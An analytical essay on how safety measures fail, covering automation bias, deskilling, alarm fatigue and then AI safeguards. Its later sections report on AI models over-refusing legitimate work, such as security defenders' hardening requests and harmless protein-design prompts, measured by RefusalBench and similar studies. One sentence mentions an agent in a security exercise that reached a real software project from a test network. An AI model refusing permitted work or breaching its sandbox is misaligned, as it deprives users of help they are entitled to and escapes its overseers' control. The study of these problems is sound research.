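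Perrow denies that Chernobyl, *Challenger*, the Bhopal chemical leak and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill were true system accidents, because people made large and avoidable mistakes in all of them. So not every disaster counts as support for his theory, but few famous examples remain besides Three Mile Island. Someone also has to decide after each accident whether the mistakes were large enough to disqualify it.

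A fair test would score many systems for complexity and coupling in advance, then compare their accident rates. Perrow complains that investigators blame whatever conditions they find after an accident and never visit the plants where the same conditions did no harm. The same criticism applies to theories built from accident reports, including his own, because they also lack this comparison.

### Normal accidents in AI

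Williams and Yampolskiy turn the theory into a checklist in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021). Users score an AI system from 1 to 5 for coupling and for complexity, and also record how soon its outputs take effect, how closely people watch it and how easily they could correct a mistake. Williams and Yampolskiy acknowledge that judgements of complexity are subjective. The scores may help a team notice that nobody could intervene in time, but there is no evidence yet that they predict accidents.

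They also apply Perrow's warning to a popular safeguard, tools that explain why a model failed. A wrong explanation can mislead operators, much as two conflicting pressure gauges added to the confusion at Three Mile Island. They still think such tools can be worth having if they are accurate enough or operators know when to doubt them.

Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, go further and predict that a normal accident in AI will eventually happen. They add two properties to Perrow's. AI is widely available, so many more people can make mistakes with it than with a reactor, and it is incomplete, meaning it works only up to a certain level of accuracy. Both seem relevant to risk, but a system that is often wrong will mostly have ordinary component failures, which Perrow's theory is not about.

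Bianchi and colleagues' evidence for complexity is also weaker than it looks. They point to the 175 billion parameters of GPT-3, a language model from 2020. A model that size is hard to understand, but Perrow's complexity concerns unexpected interactions between parts of a system. A smaller model that can read email, run programs and spend money has far more to interact with than a huge one that only translates menus. Bianchi and colleagues also present Chernobyl as a disaster that unfolded much as Perrow had described, though Perrow says it was not a system accident. If informed readers disagree about Chernobyl, they will probably also disagree about whether a future AI accident confirms the prediction.

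Events have strengthened their argument about coupling. In early 2023 they judged that AI models were not tightly coupled, because few systems connected one model to another. Agents now routinely pass their outputs to tools and other models, and during the British security exercise an agent got from a test network to a real software project. Safeguards can also be connected in less obvious ways, such as when two filters built on the same model miss the same attack.

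Bianchi and colleagues suggest loosening the connections. If a language model can operate a car, for instance, a screen could ask the driver to confirm each action. This would work for a change of route but not for emergency braking, when there is no time to ask. Even when there is time, people may approve without reading, as the Philadelphia doctors seem to have done with many of their drug alerts.

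## How people change when they are protected

Engineers can test a brake or an alarm before they install it. Testing how people will behave once they have it is harder, because people adjust their habits over hours, months or years. The driver with the blind-spot warning light, for example, might change in four ways:

- **Risk compensation.** She takes more risk because she feels better protected, for example by weaving through dense traffic.
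- **Complacency and automation bias.** Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its reliability justifies, so she may stop looking over her shoulder. Automation bias means following an automated aid, or its silence, against other available evidence. She may pull out because the light is dark, although she can hear a motorcycle.
- **Loss of skill.** After some years with the light, she judges gaps badly in a hired car that doesn't have one.
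- **Alarm fatigue.** The light often comes on for crash barriers, so she responds less to it, even when there is a car beside her.

These responses are easy to confuse in an accident report, but an experiment can separate them. Risk compensation appears while the light is working. To find complacency or automation bias, a researcher has to make the light fail and see whether the driver notices. Loss of skill appears when the driver knows the light is off and does her best without it. Alarm fatigue appears in how she responds to correct warnings. A remedy for alarm fatigue can make complacency worse, and the reverse, because alarm fatigue involves too little trust in the device and complacency too much.

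### Taxis with better brakes

From the mid-1960s, US federal rules required safety features in cars, such as seat belts and steering columns that collapse in a crash. Engineering studies estimated that road deaths would have been about 20% higher without them. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the rules had not reduced deaths. He fitted a statistical model to death rates from 1947 to 1965, projected it forward to 1972, and found that actual deaths roughly matched the projection. His figures suggested that fewer people had died inside cars, but that more pedestrians had died and non-fatal accidents had increased. Peltzman proposed that people drive faster in safer cars because speed is less dangerous to them.

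A 20% rise in dangerous driving would cancel a benefit of that size. But Peltzman's result depends on a projection of what would have happened without the rules, not on observations of drivers. Graham and Garber (1984) found that reasonable changes to his model led to an estimate that the rules had saved a substantial number of lives.

A taxi company in Munich provided a better test in the 1980s. Some of its taxis had anti-lock brakes, which let a driver keep steering while braking hard, and otherwise similar taxis had ordinary brakes. Aschenbrenner and Biehl (1994) report that the fleet had 747 accidents in three years. The taxis with anti-lock brakes had slightly more than their share, though the difference was not statistically significant. Hidden instruments in 20 of the taxis recorded more sharp braking in those with anti-lock brakes. Observers who rode as ordinary passengers, without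 knowing which brakes a taxi had, noted sharper cornering and poorer lane-keeping in the taxis with anti-lock brakes.

The main objection is that the drivers were professionals at one company, who spent all day in city traffic and had reason to hurry. They also knew their brakes well, unlike a private driver who rarely brakes hard. The sample of 747 accidents could also have been too small to detect a moderate benefit.

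Taxi drivers in Oslo also seem to have compensated for anti-lock brakes, but not for airbags. Sagberg, Fosser and Sætermo (1997) measured more than 200 taxis on the road without alerting the drivers, and found that those with anti-lock brakes followed the vehicle in front more closely, while airbags made no clear difference. Drivers can feel better brakes every day, but an airbag does nothing until a crash. The result therefore fits a review by Hedlund (2000), which concludes that people compensate only if they notice a protection, it affects how they do the task, and they have both a reason and the freedom to take more risk.

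Most later research finds that compensation cancels only part of a protection's benefit or none of it. Cohen and Einav (2003) found that as seat belt use rose in US states, deaths in cars fell and deaths among pedestrians and cyclists did not rise significantly. In contrast, Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) concluded from Washington State data that drivers fully offset the benefits of airbags and anti-lock brakes. But people who buy safer cars differ from those who don't, and correcting for this statistically is less convincing than studying a fleet in which the company decides who gets which car.

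### Watching a machine that usually works

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) ran the classic experiment on complacency. In a simple flight simulation, twenty-four people who were not pilots simultaneously kept an aircraft on course, managed its fuel and watched an automatic system that corrected engine faults. When the system missed a fault, they had to notice and correct it themselves. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. People caught about 33% of the missed faults when reliability was constant and about 82% when it varied.

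When watching the system was their only task, people detected its failures very efficiently, however reliable it was. They therefore seem to have missed failures because other work needed their attention. In a later experiment with 12 people, those whose system had constant reliability still missed failures when the automated task was in the centre of the screen, where the gauges were easier to see.

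Moray and Inagaki (2000) object that missing a failure does not prove complacency. Someone who checks each instrument exactly as often as its reliability justifies will still miss some failures while looking elsewhere. To show complacency, a researcher has to calculate the best rate of checking and find that people check less often than that. This is a good objection to calling missed failures complacency, but the failures are just as dangerous either way.

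In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested for automation bias by giving 80 students a simulated flying task with gauges that were always right. Some students also had an automated aid that pointed out events and recommended actions, and was usually but not always right. When the aid missed an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it on the same events. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it 65% of the time. The students had little training and nothing at stake, so the percentages may not apply to pilots. The comparison also covers only events on which the aid failed, so it doesn't show whether people did worse overall with the aid.

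Professionals are vulnerable too. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly suggested by a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

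| Mammograms rated correctly | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The main objection is that 30% of these suggestions were wrong, far more than with the systems hospitals use, and no patient depended on the answers. The error rate matters a great deal. Suppose that a reader is correct with probability *a* when the suggestion is right, *b* when it is wrong and *u* without any suggestion. If a share *e* of suggestions is wrong, the aid improves average accuracy when

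*e* < (*a* − *u*) / (*a* − *b*).

If the inexperienced radiologists would have rated 70% of mammograms correctly on their own (a figure chosen for illustration), the aid helps them as long as fewer than about 16% of its suggestions are wrong. The aid in the experiment would have lowered their accuracy, but one that was wrong 5% of the time would have raised it. An aid can therefore be useful despite severe automation bias. This calculation assumes that *b* stays the same as errors become rarer, but it might well fall, because people have less reason to check an aid that has almost always been right.

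Sánchez also describes a study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without prompts to 39% with them. The sample was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many errors.

Experience may protect readers from some wrong suggestions. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms in brain scans. When the AI marked something harmless, inexperienced readers called 23.3% of the scans normal, compared with 63.3% without AI, but very experienced readers did not change their ratings. Experience helped much less in the mammography experiment.

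It is less clear whether a course can replace experience. Sánchez reports a trial with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Those who received advice with deliberate errors still reasoned less accurately than those who received normal advice. Since everyone had taken the course, the trial shows that the course was not enough to prevent this, but not whether it helped. In another experiment, wrong advice misled physicians about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from AI, so part of the problem is how people take advice from any source.

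### Two cars with somebody in charge

On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla drove under the trailer of a lorry crossing the road, killing the Tesla's driver. The car's Autopilot was steering and controlling the speed, but Tesla told drivers to keep watching the road and stay ready to take over. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that during 37 minutes with Autopilot on, the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds. It had displayed several warnings, and each time a brief touch of the wheel had been enough to clear the warning. The NTSB blamed the lorry driver for failing to give way and the Tesla driver for relying too much on the automation. It also criticised a design that let drivers stop paying attention for long periods.

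On 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car under computer control hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. According to the NTSB, the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and failed to predict her path. Uber's operator, who was in the car to supervise it, had driven the same route dozens of times and was looking at a phone until about a second before the impact.

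Uber had weakened this supervision. Some months earlier it had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one, and it rarely checked the recordings of the operators. It had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency brake to keep it from interfering with Uber's software. In simulations Volvo ran for the investigators, that brake avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

Raji and Dobbe are right to call both crashes failures of supervision, but the crashes support different conclusions about safety systems. The Uber operator was a safety system that failed by not intervening, since the car would also have hit the woman if the seat had been empty. Autopilot was mainly a convenience. If its presence led the driver to stop watching, the crash is evidence that automation can cause harm, but weaker evidence that safety systems can. The crashes show that a company can have someone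 formally in charge who isn't watching the road, but they don't show how often supervisors stop paying attention.

### Bainbridge's argument

The cognitive psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had explained why such jobs are hard to do well in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Designers consider people unreliable, so they automate what they can and leave people the tasks that nobody knows how to automate.
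2. This leaves the operator with two main jobs, which are to check that the automation is working and to take over when it isn't.
3. People are bad at the first job. Even a motivated person can't keep watching a display on which almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour.
4. They become worse at the second job, because skills decline without practice. Someone who has not been controlling the process also needs time to work out what state it is in.
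5. Automation usually hands over control when something unusual has gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than before.
6. The most reliable automation may therefore require the most spending on training, because its operators have the fewest chances to practise.

Bainbridge added that the operators of her day had learned their skills by controlling plants by hand, and that their successors would not have those skills.

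Bainbridge's argument is persuasive for systems that depend on a person to take over, but it does not show that automating them makes accidents more common. Suppose that automation makes emergencies that need a person 100 times rarer, and that an unpractised operator is three times as likely to fail in each one. Accidents of this kind still fall by 97%. The argument is also weaker for machines that can stop safely, as a train often can but an aircraft in flight cannot.

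### What pilots forget

Air France flight 447 is the best-known accident that people explain this way. On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330, the same type as Qantas flight 72, was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked its speed sensors. Without reliable speeds, the autopilot disconnected and the flight computers stopped providing the protection that normally keeps an A330 from stalling. The copilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled. It hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

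The French investigators, the BEA, found that a stall warning had sounded continuously for 54 seconds without either copilot mentioning it. The warning later stopped when the measured speed became too low for the computers to treat as valid. It came back when the copilot lowered the nose, which was the right action, and this may have discouraged him from continuing.

The crash is weaker evidence of *lost* skill than it seems. According to the BEA, the copilots had received no training in flying by hand at high altitude or in handling unreliable speed readings there, so they may never have had those skills. That fits Bainbridge's worry about later generations of operators, but the remedy would be better initial training rather than refresher practice. Other crews had experienced the same fault on similar aircraft and kept control.

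Simulator tests give a more precise picture. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. Their hand-flying and instrument scanning were mostly still good, although they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of their position without a moving map and recognising a failed instrument. The main objection is that nobody had tested the same pilots years earlier, so the study can't show how much they had declined.

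Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) tested 126 airline pilots on a manual approach to landing. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, flew it less accurately than short-haul pilots. This suggests that hand-flying also gets worse when pilots practice it rarely enough, though airlines do not assign pilots to long routes at random.

### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

The most discussed study of skill loss from AI is about colonoscopies in Poland. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of quality is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

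Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. After that, the tool was on some days and off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool's introduction and the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

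As with Pittsburgh's ordering software, there was no comparison group, so other changes could explain the result:

- **Workload.** The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, partly because Poland suspended its screening programme and the centres took patients from waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests in Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that doctors may have had less time or been more tired.
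- **Patients.** Those examined later were slightly younger, which lowers the expected rate, but more of them were men, which raises it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found lower odds of detection (odds ratio 0.69). Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks that other differences probably remain.
- **Time.** The study has no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find.
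- **Chance.** The centres with the highest rates at the start fell most, as they would if they had simply had a good autumn. The rate fell by 15.1 points among the five women doctors and by only 2.9 among the 14 men, so a few people may account for much of the average.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that the number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. After AI was introduced, doctors also found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations with it, no more than they had found without it before. A heavier workload would lower detection rates both with and without AI, but so would doctors looking less carefully in all examinations. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

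A later Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted the examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Examinations with a finding | Poland, experienced | Norway, experienced | Norway, inexperienced |
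|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| With AI | 25.3% | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| Without AI, after exposure | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |
| Odds ratio, without AI, after against before (95% interval) | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

The result for experienced Norwegian doctors makes a loss as large as the Polish one unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one. It may also not be a fair test of dependence, because these doctors found no more with the AI than without it and so may not have relied on it enough to lose anything. The trial had no comparison group either, and the inexperienced doctors had up to two years to improve through ordinary practice.

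The timing also differed. Doctors in Poland worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas doctors in Norway had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the AI is gone. If so, "loss of skill" is the wrong name for it, because the Polish doctors still had the skill but had fallen into the habit of looking less carefully. Osmani similarly doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months.

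Other studies are mostly reassuring but have their own weaknesses. Okumura and colleagues studied over 4,700 matched cases across three years and found no decline in detection without AI, according to the commentary *Long-term learning and not deskilling*. The study took place at one centre, and the team included developers of the AI system. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that trainees who had learned with AI did better in their later examinations, but the study included only six doctors. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor would work with and without AI in random order.

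### Skills people never acquire

Randomised evidence is stronger for people who are still learning. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave 667 American adults fraction problems. After a short test, half had a chatbot for 11 problems, and then everyone attempted three problems alone. The chatbot group solved 71% of these, compared with 77% in the other group. An earlier experiment found a larger gap, 57% against 74%, but the exclusion of some participants had probably left more weak ones in the chatbot group.

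The whole session took about 15 minutes, which is too short for people to forget how to subtract fractions. More likely, the chatbot users had practised less or lost patience when the help disappeared without warning, especially as correct answers earned no extra money. People who had mainly asked the chatbot for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. Encouraging people to ask for hints might therefore help, but participants chose how to use the chatbot, so the two groups may already have differed in other ways.

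Similar results come from settings where more was at stake. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) reviews an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students in which unrestricted access to an AI tutor raised practice grades by 48% but lowered exam results by 17% once the tutor was gone. According to *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), tutors that guide students instead of giving answers can prevent such losses but have not yet made students perform better than those who learned without AI.

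### Alarms that are mostly false

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm for 461 patients in five San Francisco intensive care units over 31 days. There were 2,558,760 alarms, most of them silent messages on a screen. Audible alarms averaged 187 per occupied bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. Of the 12,671 abnormal-heart-rhythm alarms that specialists checked, 88.8% were false.

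Bonafide and colleagues (2015) provide the best evidence from a real hospital on whether frequent alarms make people respond less, which alarm counts alone can't show. They filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital and found that nurses took longer to respond to an alarm when they had received more alarms needing no action from the same patient in the previous two hours. The study was not a randomised experiment, and a nurse on a busy shift may have both more alarms and less time to answer them.

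Doctors also dismiss most drug safety warnings. *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (2006), a review of 17 papers, found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found almost the same range, 46.2% to 96.2%. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, doctors at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts. Nearly two decades of work on these systems seem to have done little to reduce override rates.

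### When ignoring an alarm makes sense

A high override rate may be a sign of bad alerts rather than careless doctors. If *v* is the chance that an alert is right, *L* the harm that responding to a correct alert prevents, and *c* the cost of checking it, then checking is worthwhile only if

*vL* > *c*.

When the danger is rare, *v* is small even for an accurate detector. *c* also grows with the number of alarms. A nurse in San Francisco with two patients would hear about 374 alarms in 24 hours. Spending two minutes on each would take over 12 of those hours, leaving much less time for other care. Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997) places much of the blame on designers who set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the danger is.

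But this defence applies only to alerts that people have good reason to think unimportant. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, experts judged between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate. The range was 63.4% to 100% for drug allergy alerts and 0% to 95% for drug interaction alerts. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined a system that had already screened out many unimportant alerts. Doctors still overrode 60% of the remaining alerts, and reviewers judged about a third of a sample of these overrides inappropriate. The sample came from the doctors who overrode most often, so the share among all doctors may be lower.

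An experiment by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) also suggests that people respond suboptimally to unreliable alarms. Participants did another task while alarms sounded, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were genuine. Most answered about the same share of alarms as were genuine. This is a poor strategy if they can't tell genuine alarms from false ones. Suppose 75% are genuine, and missing a genuine alarm is as bad as answering a false one. Someone who answers every alarm will be right 75% of the time, but someone who answers a random 75% of them will be right only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). But the participants were students in a laboratory, and a nurse often has other clues about which alarms matter.

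The doctor also has a conflict of interest, because the doctor bears most of *c*, in time and annoyance, while the patient suffers most of *L*. An override can therefore be sensible for the doctor but bad for the patient.

### Who changes, how fast, and what helps

| Response | Who changes | How fast | Remedy with some evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk compensation | People who notice the protection and gain something from taking more risk | Poorly measured; visible within the Munich study's three years | Making people bear more of the cost of accidents |
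| Complacency and automation bias | People who watch automation while doing other work, including experts | Within a session of an hour or two | Short spells of manual control; accountability for results |
| Loss of skill | People who stop practising; learners may never gain the skill | Probably months or years for experts, minutes for poorer results in learners | Regular practice; hints instead of answers |
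| Alarm fatigue | People who get many false or trivial warnings | Within hours | Fewer alarms, ranked by severity |

The evidence for these remedies is uneven. In Munich, accidents fell after the taxi company made its drivers pay towards repairs and threatened to dismiss those with the worst records, but this evidence comes from one company, with no control group. In a simulator study of complacency, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) found that people noticed more of an automated system's failures after doing its task by hand for ten minutes. Skitka and colleagues found that students held accountable for their overall performance or accuracy made fewer errors. Nobody has shown that either effect lasts for years in a real workplace.

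Reducing the number of alarms has the best support from practice. Whalen and colleagues (2014) report that Boston Medical Center cut audible alarms on a heart ward by 89%, mostly by changing default settings, without any known harm to patients. Ranking alerts may also help. Paterno and colleagues (2009) compared two American hospitals that used the same data on drug interactions. Doctors accepted 29% of alerts at the hospital that ranked them by severity and 10% at the one that did not. For the most severe alerts, they accepted 100% at the first hospital and 34% at the second. However, the first hospital did not let doctors override these alerts, and the Philadelphia trial showed that such a block can delay urgent treatment.

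Some remedies conflict. A stricter alarm threshold misses some real dangers, and these do more harm if staff have learned to treat silence as an all-clear. Manual practice can reduce both complacency and loss of skill, but the person gives up the automation's protection while practising. Airlines can avoid that risk by using simulators. A radiologist could avoid most of it by rating a scan before seeing the AI's suggestion. This is close to what Sánchez calls "calibrated reliance", which he presents as an idea that still needs testing.

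## Safeguards in AI systems

Most of the evidence on how people respond to protection comes from cars, cockpits and hospitals. AI developers now use similar protections. They train models to refuse dangerous requests, run filters over what goes in and comes out, and ask people to approve what an agent does. Each of these can fail in both ways:

| Safeguard | Failure by absence | Failure by presence |
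|---|---|---|
| Refusals and filters | The model helps someone attack a hospital's network | The model refuses to help the hospital's staff stop the attack |
| Automated moderation | A threat stays online | The filter removes a harmless post |
| Human approval | Someone approves a command that deletes a database | A company drops its backups because someone approves every command |

### Refusing the wrong people

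Developers train a model to refuse by rewarding it for declining certain requests. A filter is usually a second model that blocks requests or answers. Both safeguards rely mainly on the wording, and an innocent request can look just like a malicious one, as with the phishing email. Researchers measure *over-refusal*, the refusal of requests that a model should answer, with harmless prompts that look dangerous.

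*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier tests of over-refusal, in which models refuse safe prompts. XSTest uses 250 handwritten safe prompts, and models refused some of them because they resembled unsafe ones. OR-Bench uses 80,000 prompts, and among the 32 models tested, those with stronger safety training tended to over-refuse more.

RefusalBench consists of 47 sets of three biology prompts. Each set applies the same kind of protein design task to three targets: a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous germ such as tuberculosis, and one from an officially restricted germ or toxin. In May 2026 the researchers gave every prompt to 19 models five times. The most permissive models refused less than 1% of the time, and the strictest, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, refused about 95% of the time. Since a third of the prompts were harmless, Kimi must have refused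 at least roughly 85% of the harmless ones.

The researchers also wrote 15 prompts that openly asked for help with something harmful. Eight models refused at least 95% of these. Llama 3.3, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 refused about 1%, so their low refusal rates on the other prompts probably reflect a lack of safeguards more than good judgement.

To measure judgement, Weidener and colleagues subtract one refusal rate from another:

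*J* = share of restricted-target prompts refused − share of harmless prompts refused.

A model scores 0 if it refuses everything or refuses nothing. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.79, although six models refused more often. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions, with no improvement on the restricted targets.

*J*'s main weakness is that it counts every refusal of a restricted-target prompt as a success, even though these prompts describe legitimate research. For example, a model loses points if it helps with a request for a protein that binds tightly to a bacterial toxin, which could be a step towards an antidote.

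Refusals also depended on the system prompt, which gives the model its instructions. On a sample of 36 prompts, changing the system prompt moved the refusal rates of three models by 27 to 87 percentage points, but those of two Anthropic models by at most 7. A company that builds a product on one of those three models may therefore see far more or far fewer refusals than a benchmark suggests.

Security staff have particular trouble with safeguards because they use the same vocabulary as attackers. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, studied 2,390 requests from an American competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Three models refused 12.2% of the requests overall and 43.8% of those for system hardening, which means closing weaknesses before an attacker finds them.

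The model refused 21.8% of requests in which it was told the work was authorised, compared with 11.6% of other requests. Attackers make the same claim, and the model can't check it. When the researchers rephrased refused requests to leave the claim out, the refusal rate on the same tasks fell to 13.7%. Some of that fall could be chance, because a model may accept a request on the second try after refusing it on the first.

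The three models date from 2024, so these rates are out of date, and the researchers counted vague answers as refusals. Their argument that refusals hurt defenders more than attackers still seems right. An attacker can switch to a model without such training, while a defender whose employer allows only one model can't. An automated defence may also stop when the model refuses, whereas a person can rephrase the question.

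Doctors who ask about lethal doses and people who write about harming themselves could have similar problems, since their words also resemble dangerous requests. Neither study measured this, so this is an inference by analogy.

*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that developers judge a type of request by five properties: how much the answer would contribute to an attack, how bad that attack could be, how much the answer would help defenders, how often legitimate users make the request, and how technically complex the request is. This resembles the earlier calculation for requests that look alike. Developers still have to estimate the harm of rare attacks, which is much harder than counting legitimate requests.

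### Answering part of the question

With GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI switched to *safe completions*, a method that trains the model on whether its answer is safe, whatever the user seems to want. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of someone who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The person may be planning a celebration or building a bomb. If a model can only comply or refuse, its response depends on a guess about the person's intent. A model trained with safe completions can explain the subject in general terms and leave out details that would help someone do harm.

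In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue that choosing between full help and refusal works especially badly in biology and cybersecurity, where the level of detail often makes an answer dangerous. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 was safer and more helpful than o3, an earlier model trained to either help fully or refuse, and that its remaining failures were less severe. The two models differ in many other ways, but OpenAI found the same pattern in controlled experiments. This makes the result fairly convincing, though all the tests were the company's own.

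A safe completion can still give a skilled attacker the general outline that was all they lacked, or give only an outline to a defender who needs an exact command. The second problem is easy to miss because a test that counts only refusals would record partial answers as help. Nine of the 18 leading models in RefusalBench tended to give partial, hedged answers about restricted targets.

### Moderation and dialect

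Websites use automated filters because nobody could read every post. Developers usually train these filters on posts that people have labelled as abusive or harmless, so the filters can inherit the labellers' mistakes. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* that models trained on widely used collections of labelled tweets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. Labellers marked fewer of these tweets as offensive when the researchers drew their attention to the dialect. As with the hospitals' cost label, the problem began with the labels that developers treated as correct.

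Later results for language models are mixed. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) tested how often models refuse harmless tasks when the prompt assigns them a persona from a particular social group. The Llama 3 models almost never refused, but a medium-sized Gemma 2 model refused 13.2% of the time when asked to judge offensiveness. The earliest Gemma models refused less often, so newer models are not always better. These tests don't show whether moderation filters still misjudge dialect, because refusing to adopt a persona is a different error from removing somebody's post.

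### Someone to approve and someone to blame

Many governments respond to worries about automated decisions by requiring a person to oversee them. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and argues roughly as follows:

1. People generally can't provide the oversight that the policies ask for, partly because of automation bias.
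2. The policies nevertheless make a faulty algorithm look safe enough to adopt.
3. When the algorithm does harm, the agency and the vendor can point to the person who was supposed to catch it.

Green would instead have agencies justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that the planned oversight works, before they adopt it.

The first step alone describes weak protection, which is failure by absence. Oversight fails by presence only if the agency would have rejected the algorithm or added a better check had there been no oversight. This is plausible, but a survey of policies can't establish what agencies would have done without oversight, because policies record only what governments required.

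Elish (2019) develops the third step in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A *moral crumple zone* is a person who had little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation. Elish's main example is Three Mile Island. The control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water in the steam generators, so operators had to infer the level from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Early headlines attributed the accident to human error.

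Elish also applies the idea to the Uber crash in Arizona, after which the operator faced possible criminal charges. That case is less clear, because the operator was looking at a phone. But the operator could be at fault and still draw attention away from the managers who had removed the second operator.

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) provide a partial test in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*. In four experiments, about 1,800 people imagined a two-member bank team that had made a harmful mistake with loans. They rated a human member's responsibility 7 to 14 points higher (out of 100) when the other member was an AI than when it was a person, even when they imagined themselves as the human member.

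The result fits Elish's idea but doesn't show that the blame was misplaced. Software can't be held accountable for a mistake, so it may be reasonable to expect more of the person working with it. The researchers did not preregister the experiments, and imagined cases may not predict what courts or employers do. Studies of driving have had conflicting results. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) reports that one study found people blamed the automated member of a driving team less when both drivers erred, while another found that they blamed automated drivers more.

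### What approval prompts catch

Bianchi and colleagues suggested that a confirmation screen would loosen the coupling between a language model and a car, but they did not test this. Coding agents, which write software and run commands on a developer's computer, now provide a test because many of them ask for permission first.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic figure was 93%. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because most commands are harmless. If only 3% of commands were bad, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%. Finding out what users miss requires testing them with deliberately planted bad commands.

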